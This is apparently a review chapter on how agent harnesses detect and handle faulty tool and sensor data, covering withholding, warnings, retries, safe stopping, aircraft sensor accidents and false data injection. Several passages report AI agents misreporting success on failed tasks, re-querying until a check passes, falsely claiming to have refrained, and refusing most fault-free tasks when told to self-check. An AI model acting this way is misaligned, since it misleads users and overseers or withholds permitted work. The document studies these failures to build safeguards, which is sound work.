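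Statisticians call the choice to give no answer a reject option. C. K. Chow (not the Chow who worked on parity relations) derived the basic rule in 1970. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and giving no answer carries a loss of c, the system should give no answer whenever the probability of error exceeds c. In the example, c is 20/1,000, which gives the 2% limit for an agent with no check. Doctors use similar reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer that finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value.

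Chow's rule doesn't need an exact probability, only an estimate on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if c is 0.2, a classifier should answer whether its confidence is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above the threshold of 0.8. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the probabilities contain large errors. This is a serious problem for agents, because few operators know whether a tool returns wrong values 0.1% or 1% of the time, and the right action can depend on which it is.

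### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues compared several ways of responding to a failed check. Seven open-weight models counted records in the faulty catalogue, where repeating a query always gave the same wrong count. The last column of the table uses the losses from the example above, 1,000 for a wrong answer and 20 for no answer.

| What the harness did | Wrong count | Correct count | No count | Expected loss per faulty run |
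|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 742 |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 704 |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 197 |
| Withheld the failed value | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 36 |

The experiment separates three factors. The first is evidence that the count is wrong, which here comes from the count check's extra queries. To measure its effect, Dip and colleagues used a second language model as a judge. When the judge didn't see the results of the extra queries, 71.7% of answers were wrong if the harness passed on the judge's verdict as advice, and 70.8% were wrong if the harness blocked the results the judge suspected. Blocking barely helped because the judge had no good basis for choosing what to block. When the judge did see the results of the extra queries, blocking reduced wrong answers to 6.1%, but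 advice still left 71.2% wrong.

Agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They gave the number anyway, apparently because they interpreted the task as requiring one. The warning was far more effective when agents were also allowed to answer "cannot be determined", although the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. The same permission without any evidence left 73.3% of answers wrong.

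*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) also found that agents have a strong "compulsion to act", and that explicitly allowing them to quit made them much safer with little loss of helpfulness. Those tests involved risky and ambiguous situations, which an agent may be able to recognise for itself, but an agent that receives a wrong but plausible count has no reason to quit.

The third ingredient is enforcement, where the harness decides what happens to a failed result. SilentGuard repeats a failed query once. If the result fails again, SilentGuard removes the count from the response and tells the model not to guess. It accepts a final count only from a query that passed the check and has at least as many conditions as any other in the run, so the agent can't answer with a verified count for an easier question. After rejecting two unverified answers, the harness itself answers that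 the count cannot be determined.

Hiding the failed count from the agent is important. In a variant that accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong on average, and 24.8% were wrong for one model. In about half of those wrong answers, the agent kept sending queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

The three GPT-5.6 models responded very differently to warnings, but withholding worked for all of them. The table shows the share of wrong answers under silent faults.

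| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol reported the most wrong counts without a check but responded best to a warning. On fault-free tasks, the three models averaged 92.1% accuracy without a check, 71.8% in the warning condition and 98.1% in the withholding condition. The drop in the warning condition is puzzling, since the count check should not fail on a working service. Dip and colleagues could not investigate the drop because the models ran on a company's internal platform and they had only the models' answer counts.

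### What withholding gives up

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. Correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of this drop probably came from the fault that makes the service ignore the word "not", because it causes the check to fail even though the original count is correct.

The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the check was designed to catch. Dip and colleagues ran the harness without a model on the six fault types written after the method was finished. Withholding reduced wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, but it also reduced correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%.

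Researchers who study the reject option describe this trade-off using coverage, the share of cases in which the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Dip and colleagues combined their results for faulty and fault-free runs to estimate both measures for a service that fails in 25% of runs. Without a guard, agents would answer 90% of the time with a risk of 24.6%. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of the time with a risk of 3.3%. An operator has to compare both measures, because a system that never answers has no risk but is useless.

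Withholding a value because of a false alarm takes away data that the agent needs, so SilentGuard withholds a value only if it estimates the failed check's false-alarm rate at 1% or less. Exact checks meet this limit, but none of the rules learned from clean runs of ToolMaze did, so the harness only warned about values that broke them. On 80 ToolMaze tasks, withholding these values gave a slightly lower success rate than warning (32.1% compared with 33.5%).

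### Warnings that name another tool

Panthi and Abdelfattah obtained much better results from warnings. When a tool's output breaks a learned rule, their Outcome Monitors leave the output visible and add a note that the agent can ignore. The note names the broken rule and lists tools that could do the same step, including the original tool. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Across the 320 pairs of runs, the notes turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. A fifth model improved from 5 completed tasks to 20.

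The researchers then varied the note's content. They tested two DeepSeek models on 57 other tasks with no warning, with a general warning on every tool return, or with that warning plus a list of alternative tools.

| Version | Completed, out of 114 runs |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 |
| Warning without alternative tools | 30 |
| Warning with alternative tools | 43 |

The list of tools therefore seems to account for the gain. Describing the exact problem worked no better than a general caution, and a note on a later, correct return did about as well as one on the suspect return. These comparisons could have missed differences smaller than about 18 percentage points, so describing the problem or placing the note on the suspect return may still help. After a note in the main experiment, agents chose a listed substitute 48.6% of the time, another tool 33.5% and the original tool 14.0%.

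A warning had almost no effect on wrong answers in the catalogue, but a note more than doubled completion in ToolMaze. The main difference is what the agent could do next. In ToolMaze, 91.5% of the notes offered at least two options. In the catalogue, the fault affected every repeat of the query, and the agent had no obvious substitute. When Dip and colleagues added the names of recovery tools to their warning, the agents became readier to stop but no better at finding the count. Wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%, and correct answers from 14.1% to 9.8%.

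The same contrast appears in tests on nine real services. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one condition misnamed. Their harness stopped requests that used the wrong name and returned the names the service accepts. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. In another test, the documentation for iNaturalist gave the right name but the wrong date format, so a list of names could not help. The harness cut wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

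A harness can therefore combine the two methods by withholding a value that fails an exact check and listing other tools that could supply it. The list is most useful when the fault would otherwise stop the agent from completing the task. In customer-service tasks with an invalid order status, notes raised one model's completions from 6 to 20 out of 50. When the fault broke a relation between prices and totals, the model completed 35 tasks with or without notes. Notes can also do harm when they are false alarms. In 114 fault-free ToolMaze runs, false alarms were followed by five extra successes and five extra failures.

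### Retrying a call

The simplest way to replace a suspect value is to repeat the call. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second result. When a ToolMaze fault affected only the first call, the harness raised success from 39.9% to 60.4%, better than SilentGuard's 47.6%. When the fault affected every call, success rose only from 25.6% to 27.0%. On the real services with wrong documentation, 89.5% of answers were still wrong. The harness also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per ToolMaze run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard.

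Even so, an agent may have to retry such an action after an explicit error. If a payment request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the customer has paid. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated billing, email and other services with failures of this kind. Six leading models usually looked up the record before trying again. When the service had completed the action and only the confirmation was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. But when the request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing and the agents often sent another, so 56% of runs ended with a duplicate.

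Checking the record is safe only if the agent knows how long a request can remain in progress. In one experiment, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Even when the harness assumed a limit of one hour and waited that long before checking the record, only 84% of runs completed every action exactly once.

Services can prevent duplicate actions with idempotency keys. The agent sends a unique label with each request and reuses it when retrying, and the service carries out only one request with that label. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had omitted the key from its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

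The harness can prevent those mistakes by managing the keys itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a protocol in which a program calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time interval. The harness should save the key with the original request, because recalculating it for a retry in the next interval would produce a different one.

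### Recalculating and rolling back

A harness can calculate a replacement value instead of asking the agent to recover. Dip and colleagues built a version that recalculates a failed count using other queries and shows the result if it passes a check. On the faults it was designed for, 57.3% of answers were correct and 3.0% were wrong. This made it far more useful than SilentGuard, which got 2.4% correct and 1.7% wrong.

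On the new fault types, the repair program returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones in 216 tasks, and it labelled 49 of the wrong counts as verified. For a fault that imitated a database with one part failing to respond in time, 16 of 36 counts were correct without any guard, but only 2 were correct after the program's attempted repairs. Labelling a wrong count as verified is worse than giving it without a label, because the label gives the user a reason not to check.

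Whether to repair or withhold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the original faults, SilentGuard scores better than automatic repair only if the harm of a wrong answer exceeds about 44 times the benefit of a correct one. On the new faults, the threshold is 0.8 times. Automatic repair is therefore attractive when an operator knows which faults a tool has and has tested the repair on them. Otherwise the harness should at least label any repaired number as a recalculation and show how it was obtained.

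When an error comes from the agent's own work, the harness can let the agent try again. Dubey took 55 runs in which a check had found a wrong answer, returned each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and varied what the agent was told before it continued.

| Message before the agent continued | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
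| The details of the error, including values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The 16% is how often a fresh attempt succeeds by chance. Only the message naming the failed check did statistically significantly better than that after correction for multiple comparisons. More detailed messages did not help further, although 26 of the 55 contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It spoiled no correct answers because the checks had raised no false alarms.

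Most of these failures were arithmetic mistakes or missing calls, and the correct tool results were still available. But if a tool is broken, an agent that goes back a few steps gets the same bad result again. Dubey's system therefore escalates a malformed tool result instead of trying to repair it. Going back also restores only the agent's conversation. It does not recall an email or reverse a payment, so the harness needs a record of the actions the agent took after the point it returns to.

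### Stopping safely

Halting is safe only if the agent stops before leaving something half done. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling models to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory requirements. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Stopping at that point leaves the traveller without a seat, so the loss from halting can be far more than 20.

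The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each pair the agent should complete the task, and in the other a single change, such as a failed tool or conflicting evidence, means it should stop. The pairing prevents an agent from scoring well by always refusing. On average, the 17 models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but got both versions right in only 59.5% of pairs. When the problem appeared only after the agent had started using tools, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the evidence.

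The models were also no more cautious when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that required only a report. An agent following the decision rule would require much stronger evidence to take such an action than to write a report. Since models do not reliably do this, developers should set the limits in the harness, with a separate limit for each action.

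The harness can also control the order of the work by holding back each irreversible call until all the values it depends on have passed their checks. For example, it can require the agent to find a replacement flight and confirm its price and availability before cancelling the original booking. If a check fails, the task stops before the irreversible call is made, when stopping does little harm.

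### Continuing in a reduced mode

Control engineers often prefer to keep a damaged system running, even if it performs less well. If a sensor fails, a supervising program may switch to other sensors or adjust the controller to keep the machine stable. An agent can similarly continue without a suspect tool. It might read data but make no changes, or ask a person to approve each action.

The agent may also be able to give a weaker answer. Suppose the catalogue ignores the quality-control condition but counts tumour records correctly. The agent can't say how many of the 120 tumour records have passed quality control, but it can say that at most 120 have. If the user only wants to know whether there are at least 200 usable samples, the agent can answer no.

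An agent can continue in reduced operation when the rest of the task doesn't depend on the missing value. It can write a report on six hospitals without one hospital's figures, as long as it also leaves out the overall total or says which hospital the total excludes. If the agent needs the missing value to calculate a drug dose, it should stop. The harness can tell these cases apart more reliably if it records which earlier values each result came from.

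An agent in reduced mode should not silently replace the missing count with an estimate, because later steps may treat the estimate as a measurement. The harness can store the value as "unknown" and reject any call that requires a number there.

### What to tell the user

A user can't rely on an agent's final message to learn that something went wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs and found that agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed airline and retail tasks. Language models that judged the runs often missed these false claims because they relied on the agent's confident closing words. In Li's experiments, agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

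An agent that stops may also fail to explain itself. In 17.8% of the *AgentAbstain* runs that called for stopping, the agent held back from the harmful action but neither said it was refusing nor asked for clarification, leaving the user unaware that the task needs attention. In another 2.6%, it claimed to have refrained after taking the action, or refused in words while still delivering what it should have withheld, which means many of these users were told something false.

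The harness should therefore write the essential parts of the report from its own log. For the catalogue, a useful message might name the missing value, the reason, the actions taken and a possible next step: "The number of tumour samples that passed quality control could not be determined. The catalogue's counts contradict each other, and a repeat gave the same result. No records were changed. The laboratory's register may have the figure." If it is unclear whether a payment went through, the message should say so and warn the user not to pay again before checking.

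The message should leave out the suspect number unless the user needs it to investigate. People may remember "120" and forget the warning beside it, just as agents reported counts that had been flagged. An engineer tracing the fault needs the number but can get it from the log.

### The cost of halting too often

A halt causes a smaller loss than acting on a wrong value, but halts can happen far more often. Suppose 0.1% of 10,000 returns are wrong and the harness halts whenever a learned rule raises an alarm. At the rates given earlier, it would stop about 8 wrong values and 139 correct ones. If each halt causes a loss of 20, the halts cause a total loss of about 2,900. Halting is worthwhile if each wrong value would have caused a loss of 1,000, since it prevents losses of about 8,000, but it does more harm than good if each would have caused a loss of only 50, since it then prevents losses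 of about 400.

Agents that check themselves can become too cautious. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers under faults fell to 4.5%. But accuracy on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused most of them. SilentGuard did only slightly better under faults but was right on 98.1% of fault-free tasks, so a test with only faulty runs would miss most of the difference between the two methods.

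Frequent false alarms may also make people careless. A person who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row is likely to approve the next one without reading it, and the halt then only delays the mistake. An operator can reduce this risk by using warnings for minor, reversible steps and asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo.

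## Physical sensors, cameras and screens

The way a sensor's readings change over time often indicates what kind of fault it has. This is useful because an agent can't rephrase a query to a thermometer, as it can with a database.

### How sensors fail

The table takes a greenhouse thermometer whose true reading is about 22°C.

| Fault | What the thermometer does | Test most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
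| Bias | Always reads 3 degrees too high | Comparison with another sensor or a known reference, such as melting ice |
| Drift | Reads 0.1 degrees higher each day | A CUSUM on the difference from an independent reading |
| Freezing | Repeats 22.4 all night while the greenhouse cools | A count of identical readings in a row |
| Spike | Reads 85 once, between two readings of 22 | A limit on the change from one reading to the next |
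| Dropout | Sends nothing, or a placeholder such as −999 | A check on the time of the latest measurement |

Bias is the hardest fault to detect, because a thermometer that has always read 3 degrees too high produces readings that look normal. Drift also passes a limit on sudden changes, because an error that grows by 0.1 degrees a day takes a month to reach 3 degrees.

A test for frozen sensors needs a threshold, since working sensors also repeat readings. If a working thermometer repeats its previous rounded value 80% of the time, and the repeats are independent, it will produce ten repeats in a row about 11% of the time but thirty in a row only 0.1% of the time. A quicker test is to cause a change. If the agent turns on the heating and the reading doesn't move, either the thermometer or the heater has failed.

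Software can also make one fault look like another. If a data logger fills gaps with the last value received, a dropout looks like a frozen sensor, so the harness should pass on the time of the measurement, not the time of the reply. Cameras can also black out or freeze, and *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), a study of robot models, treats these as separate faults. A black image is obviously uninformative, but a frozen one looks like a good picture of a still scene.

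### Three aircraft accidents

Airliners carry duplicate sensors and automatic checks, and official investigations of three crashes describe how those arrangements failed.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, a repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. The miscalibrated vane read about 21 degrees too high, and an automatic system called MCAS relied on it alone. The reading indicated an approaching stall, in which the wing loses lift, so MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots tried to raise it. Comparing this vane with the other, which was working, would not have shown which was wrong, but a disagreement was enough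 reason to turn MCAS off, because the aircraft could fly without it. On the previous flight, with the same fault, the crew had switched off the electric trim that MCAS used and landed safely. Boeing's revised version compares the vanes and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, had three sets of speed probes. In June 2009 ice crystals blocked them over the Atlantic, and the measured speeds became unreliable at the same time. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, explains that the flight computers discard a speed that differs too much from the other two, and also check for a drop of more than 30 knots in one second in the agreed speed. The second test is useful against icing because it doesn't assume that most probes are right. The computers detected the problem, but the response to it failed. The autopilot disconnected, and the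 aircraft lost its protection against stalling. Valid speeds returned within about a minute, but by then the pilots had raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people.

One of the aircraft's validity checks made it harder for the pilots to respond. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning. During the fall, the measured speeds sometimes dropped below that limit while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. A rule that discards implausible data can therefore discard correct data when someone needs it.

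In the third accident, voting failed. XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed off the French coast near Perpignan in November 2008 during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. The BEA found that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three and froze during the flight, fixing both at similar angles. When the crew slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to demonstrate its stall protection, the computers rejected the only correct sensor because it disagreed with the other two, and the protection never engaged. Other mistakes contributed, including choosing such a low altitude. But the two frozen sensors had stopped responding to changes in the aircraft's flight, so a freeze test could have cast doubt on their readings. A harness should test each sensor's readings individually before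 including them in a vote.

### How a satellite receiver checks itself

Satellite navigation receivers in aircraft use receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) to detect a bad signal and, with enough satellites, exclude it.

A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. From these distances it works out four unknowns: its position in three dimensions and the error of its own clock. A clock error of a millionth of a second changes every measured distance by about 300 metres. Four satellites are just enough to solve for the four unknowns, but four distances will nearly always fit some position and clock error exactly, even if one of them is wrong. A fifth satellite lets the receiver check the distances, because if all five don't fit any single position and clock error, at least one is wrong.

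With five satellites, a receiver can detect a fault but can't tell which satellite is faulty. It could leave out each satellite in turn, but the remaining four would always fit. With six, leaving one out still leaves five, which fit only if all five are correct. If satellite D is faulty, the only consistent group is the one without D, so the receiver can exclude D and carry on. These numbers match the rule for structured residuals, with four unknowns and either no satellite ignored, to detect a fault, or one ignored, to identify it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots gives the same minimums and allows a barometric altimeter to replace one satellite.

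Satellites bunched together in one part of the sky provide poor checks on each other, so the receiver also calculates how large a position error could go undetected with the satellites it has. It compares that error with the limit for the phase of flight, such as 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) on some approaches. If the possible error is larger, it warns the pilot that it can't guarantee the position, even though it has found no fault. An agent's harness could make the same distinction by marking readings as "checked" or "could not be checked" instead of passing both on as normal. Basic RAIM assumes that only one satellite is wrong at a time, so, like the A320's vote, it can fail when more than one source is wrong.

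### Sensor data in a model's prompt

A language model needs to understand sensor data before it can judge whether the data is right. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* by giving four open-weight models sensor data that supported one answer and a user's statement that supported another. For example, motion data from a wearable device showed that the user was walking, but the user claimed to be sitting. The sensor was always right. The table shows how often each model chose the sensor's answer from four options.

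| Sensor data | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B | Qwen3-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion statistics as bare numbers | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Event log from a smart home | 10.4% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 37.5% |
| Labelled health readings | 55.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 51.7% |

With the motion data, the models followed the user's claim at least 90% of the time. The paper calls this authority inversion, because a designer would normally want the measurement to outweigh the claim. Sycophancy can't fully explain it, since the Llama model had not been trained to follow instructions or suit human preferences.

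With the motion data, the models probably followed the user because the user's sentence was the only evidence they could understand, so "trust" may be the wrong word. The data consisted of entries such as an average acceleration of 0.2801 along one axis, which few people could interpret either. When two of the models received sensor data with no competing statement, they chose the right answer only 28.6% to 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The health readings were easier because each came with a name and the person's usual value, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a baseline of 65. The models rarely followed the user on these, but Llama and GLM mostly chose an answer that neither the user nor the readings supported.

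Zhang and colleagues also altered the models' activations to weaken the user's influence. This raised accuracy on the motion tasks from almost nothing to between 21.9% and 27.5%, about the level of guessing. The models became less likely to repeat the user's claim but still couldn't interpret the sensor data. All four models are small, and larger ones may interpret such data better. The result still matters for faulty sensors, because a model has to be able to interpret sensor data to detect errors in it.

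The obvious remedy is to process the readings first. *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) compared raw and summarised data from a simulated air-conditioning system with nine sensors. The models had to detect each hour whether the equipment had a fault, such as a refrigerant leak or a blocked filter. They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are right. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.84 with summary statistics and 0.79 to 0.81 with raw readings, while a set of simple statistical rules scored 0.85.

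These scores are less impressive than they look because about 73% of the hours contained a fault, so a program that raised an alarm every hour would also have scored 0.84. The rules apparently did raise an alarm every hour. The model with summary statistics did nearly the same, finding 99% of the faults but also flagging nearly all the healthy hours. In one setup with raw readings, the model missed more faults but correctly passed roughly a fifth of the healthy hours. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that summaries improve a model's judgement.

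Even when Lee and colleagues added the correct answers from earlier periods to the prompt as feedback, most models kept reporting faults through a long stretch that had none. One version of GPT-4o stopped, but then missed the next real fault. These models are old by late 2026, and the faults were in the equipment, while every sensor read correctly. Lee and colleagues leave the harder task of telling equipment faults from sensor drift to future work. For now, it seems wiser to have ordinary code run the tests in the first table and give the model the results. *SenseAgent* (2026) similarly favours specialised tools and checks for motion data over prompting a general model with raw readings.

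### Cameras and screens

When a task involves images, the model can often see the evidence itself, so a wrong tool output conflicts with what it sees. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about pictures using tools that read text, detect objects and estimate depth. They asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each tool call. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% did the reverse.

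To find out how often faulty tools were to blame, the researchers had another model label a sample of tool outputs as right or wrong. In 309 cases, the agent was right before it received a wrong output. It then changed to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases (13.9%). This is a rough estimate, because two rounds of labelling disagreed on 35% of the sample.

In a controlled test, Liu and colleagues showed a model pictures known to contain a certain object and inserted a false report that a detector had not found it. The model's average probability that the object was visible was 0.993 after a correct report and 0.142 after the false one. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted what it saw raised the latter figure only to 0.461. The instruction did no harm when the report agreed with the picture, but the test included no cases in which the detector was right and the model had misread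 the image.

Agents that operate computers depend on screenshots. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added nine common disturbances, including pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, accidental clicks and a lost network connection, to a standard set of desktop tasks. The best existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.21% of the undisturbed tasks and an average of 18.1% across the nine disturbances. The published average of 18.74% includes the undisturbed tasks.

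The effect varied widely by type of disturbance. Success fell to 10.28% with pop-ups and 11.69% with a changed resolution, but only to 23.31% with stray marks on the screen. Most of these disturbances obstruct the agent without giving it false information. However, the agents made two mistakes that also matter when data is false. They assumed the computer was working normally at the start, so they kept trying to use a network that wasn't there. And when something outside their control closed a window, they thought their own last action had closed it.

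Sun and colleagues added an "onlooker", a second model that checks the computer before the task begins and describes every change on the screen. The onlooker and further training together raised the success rate to 21.51% on tasks with pop-ups and from 10.48% to 20.15% on tasks with unexpected login requests. They barely improved it when the screen resolution changed (12.53%). These success rates are very low by late 2026 standards, so the pattern of mistakes is more informative than the figures.

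### Models in control of machines

Few published experiments have falsified a sensor on a machine controlled by a language model, and those that have test narrow cases.

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, gave a simulated robot arm out-of-date positions for a block it had to pick up. Llama 3 planned the movements in one set of runs and a fixed script planned them in another. Both succeeded in all 15 runs. The positions were half a second old, which put the block 2.5 centimetres from where it really was. The gripper could tolerate an error of about 3.5 centimetres, so these successes aren't evidence that the model handled the fault. Joy had meant to test delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulation had only half a second of history when the model queried the position.

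A model can also appear robust because it ignores the sensor. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, and added errors of 5 centimetres and 8 degrees to the robot's reading of where its hand was. Two models performed exactly as before because their code never passed that reading to the network. A third, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 96% of runs when only the reading it received was wrong. Success fell to 47% when the same errors reached the controller that moves the arm, so a test that corrupted only the model's input would have missed most of the effect.

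An experiment with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, found the opposite. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) fed a simulated robot scans that showed obstacles where there were none. DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned or stopped the robot as the false scan implied in all 30 runs of each of three versions. But the prompt described the surroundings only through that scan, so the model had nothing to compare it with. The 30 runs also repeated the same input at a setting that removes most randomness, so they are closer to one observation per version than to thirty.

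In a fourth experiment, reported in *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) had models steer a simulated mixing plant through several failures, including a faulty sensor. A monitoring program had already identified the fault for the models, so the runs measured only how well they responded to it. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 10 of 10 sensor-fault runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 6 of 10, failing when it chose a bypass although the normal route still worked.

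Results from text-only tasks can't fill this gap. In the search experiments of Yang and colleagues, a false result stayed the same whatever the agent did with it, but a machine's actions change its next readings. An agent that heats a greenhouse because the thermometer reads too low may see the temperature rise and learn something about the fault, or it may see a frozen value and keep heating. Physical tolerances also matter, as the gripper showed, and a reading can go out of date while the model is still thinking. An adoption rate measured on search results is therefore not a reliable guide to how often a robot would have an accident. Text tests can still reveal weaknesses that probably carry over to robots. *HEAL* (2025), for example, found that models planning for robots failed to reconcile a task with a scene description that contradicted it, and produced plans that referred to the wrong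 objects.

### Fast checks beneath a slow model

Vyas and colleagues designed their system so that the language model's decisions are never final. Ordinary code monitors the plant and reports a fault. The model then chooses a route back to normal operation and proposes settings for pumps and valves. A simulation tests the proposal, and fixed rules check the outcome against the plant's safety limits. If the proposal fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a set number of attempts, a conventional safety procedure takes over.

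The checks corrected some mistakes. When a reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two further attempts on average but succeeded in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four, mostly because it ran out of attempts before making an acceptable proposal. The safety procedure then took over. Vyas and colleagues counted this as a failure of the model, though an operator would want the procedure to take over in that situation.

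The right check depends on the decision. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, recommend rules for choices such as which valve to open, because rules are quick and can reject a valve that doesn't exist. But rules can't detect that a temperature target is out of reach because the cooling is already at its maximum, so changes to such targets need a simulation. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) similarly uses a forecasting model to predict how a proposed action would change a tank's level in data from a water-treatment plant.

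A false sensor reading can defeat either check. If the gauge shows that a full tank is half empty, a simulation that starts from that reading will wrongly show that adding water is safe. The sensor tests must therefore run before the simulation. If a reading is suspect, the simulation should cover the range of possible levels, and the proposed action is safe only if it works at every level in that range.

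Speed is the other reason to keep conventional checks underneath the model. In the process-control experiments, whole runs took between 31 and 54 seconds, and each model call took about 2 to 3 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a tank that fills over several minutes, but a vehicle moving at 1 metre per second would travel 2 or 3 metres before the model answered. In Joy's simulation, the safety monitor checked the arm 240 times per simulated second, or roughly 500 to 700 times during a call of that length. The tutorial therefore leaves the fast control loops to conventional controllers and gives the model only occasional, slower decisions.

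The delay can also make a plan out of date by the time it arrives. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, ran a language model planner on two physical robots and told it to treat each description of the surroundings as a snapshot that might no longer hold. The instructions specified what the robot had to observe again after moving, such as an object's position. The robot's software also returned the reason for each failed action, because the model might otherwise invent a plausible but wrong one. A harness can also guard against outdated plans by giving every command an expiry time and rechecking the readings it depends on just before the machine moves.

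A fast layer can still fail if its own sensors are wrong. MCAS was quick, conventional and free of any language model, but it acted on bad data from one angle-of-attack vane. The layer that protects a machine from the model's mistakes needs at least one sensor that the model's plan did not rely on, and a limit on how far it can move the machine based on a single reading.

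## When the falsehood is deliberate

An accidental fault usually breaks some relation between the readings, and breaks none only by chance. But someone who falsifies data on purpose and knows which relation the harness checks can choose false values that satisfy it.

### False readings that still add up

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows how this works in a power grid. The control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid from meter readings. The readings follow the same kind of equation as the tank's, z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings, x the unknown true quantities and e the meters' small random errors. The centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, calculates the residual z − Hx̂, and treats a large residual as a sign of bad data.

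Suppose a falsifier adds errors a = Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the unknown quantities. The best-fitting estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The estimate is now wrong by c, but the residual has not changed. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) points out that the alarm is therefore no more likely to go off than with unaltered readings. Power engineers already had methods for finding several related errors at once, but all of them relied on this residual to detect a problem.

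The tank shows the same thing with four readings.

| Reading | Honest value in litres | Falsified value |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 400 | 400 |
| Inflow | 50 | 120 |
| Outflow | 30 | 30 |
| Level at the end | 420 | 490 |

The falsified readings balance, because 400 + 120 − 30 = 490. Here c is a false extra inflow of 70 litres, and Hc contains the two changes needed to support it. If the falsifier had raised only the gauge reading, the residual would have been 70.

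### Which readings to protect

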